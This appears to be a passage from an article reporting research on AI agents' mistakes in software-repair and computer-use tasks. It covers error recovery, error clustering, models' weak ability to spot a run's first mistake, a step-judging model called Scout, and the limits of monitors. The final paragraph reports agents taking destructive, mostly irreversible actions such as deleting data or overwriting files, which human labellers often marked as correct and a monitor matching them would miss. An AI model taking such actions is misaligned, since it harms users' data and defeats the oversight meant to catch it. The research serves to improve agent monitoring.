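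A mistake was not always fatal either. Of the runs with an identifiable first mistake, 30.5 per cent still solved the task. Noticing the mistake barely changed the odds:

| Type of task | Solved after noticing the mistake | Solved without noticing it |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 76% | 76% |
| Computer use | 18% | 16% |

Pooling all the runs would make noticing a mistake look harmful, because agents noticed mistakes mostly in computer use, where they seldom recovered whether or not they noticed. The researchers attribute the difference between the two kinds of task to feedback. In software repair, a failing test can expose an error and a passing test can confirm the correction, even if the agent never mentions the error. In computer use, an agent may know that something is wrong without learning how to fix it.

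This evidence is preliminary, and Rahman and colleagues call it "directional". A language model judged whether the agent had noticed its mistake, and the draft still marks part of the recovery analysis as pending. An agent noticing its own mistake is also different from an outside alarm that stops the agent before it acts or brings in someone who knows the answer.

An early alarm could help because errors come in runs. In software repair, a step was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 per cent after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 per cent. One error may cause the next, but hard tasks would also produce clusters of errors, so these figures don't show how many errors an early correction would prevent.

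Other language models were poor at finding the first mistake, even when given the complete run. The best of six identified the exact step in 26.8 per cent of failed software runs and 32.3 per cent of failed computer-use runs. A live monitor would have less information, because the later steps wouldn't have happened yet.

The researchers also trained a small model, Scout, to judge the steps of a run. When Scout chose the best of several finished attempts at each task, success on a set of terminal tasks rose from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent. Choosing among finished attempts works only if the bad ones can be thrown away.

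The researchers found 65 unsafe actions, such as deleting data or overwriting files, and three-quarters of them were irreversible. Human labellers marked 54 per cent of these actions as correct steps, so a monitor that matched their labels perfectly would have let those through.
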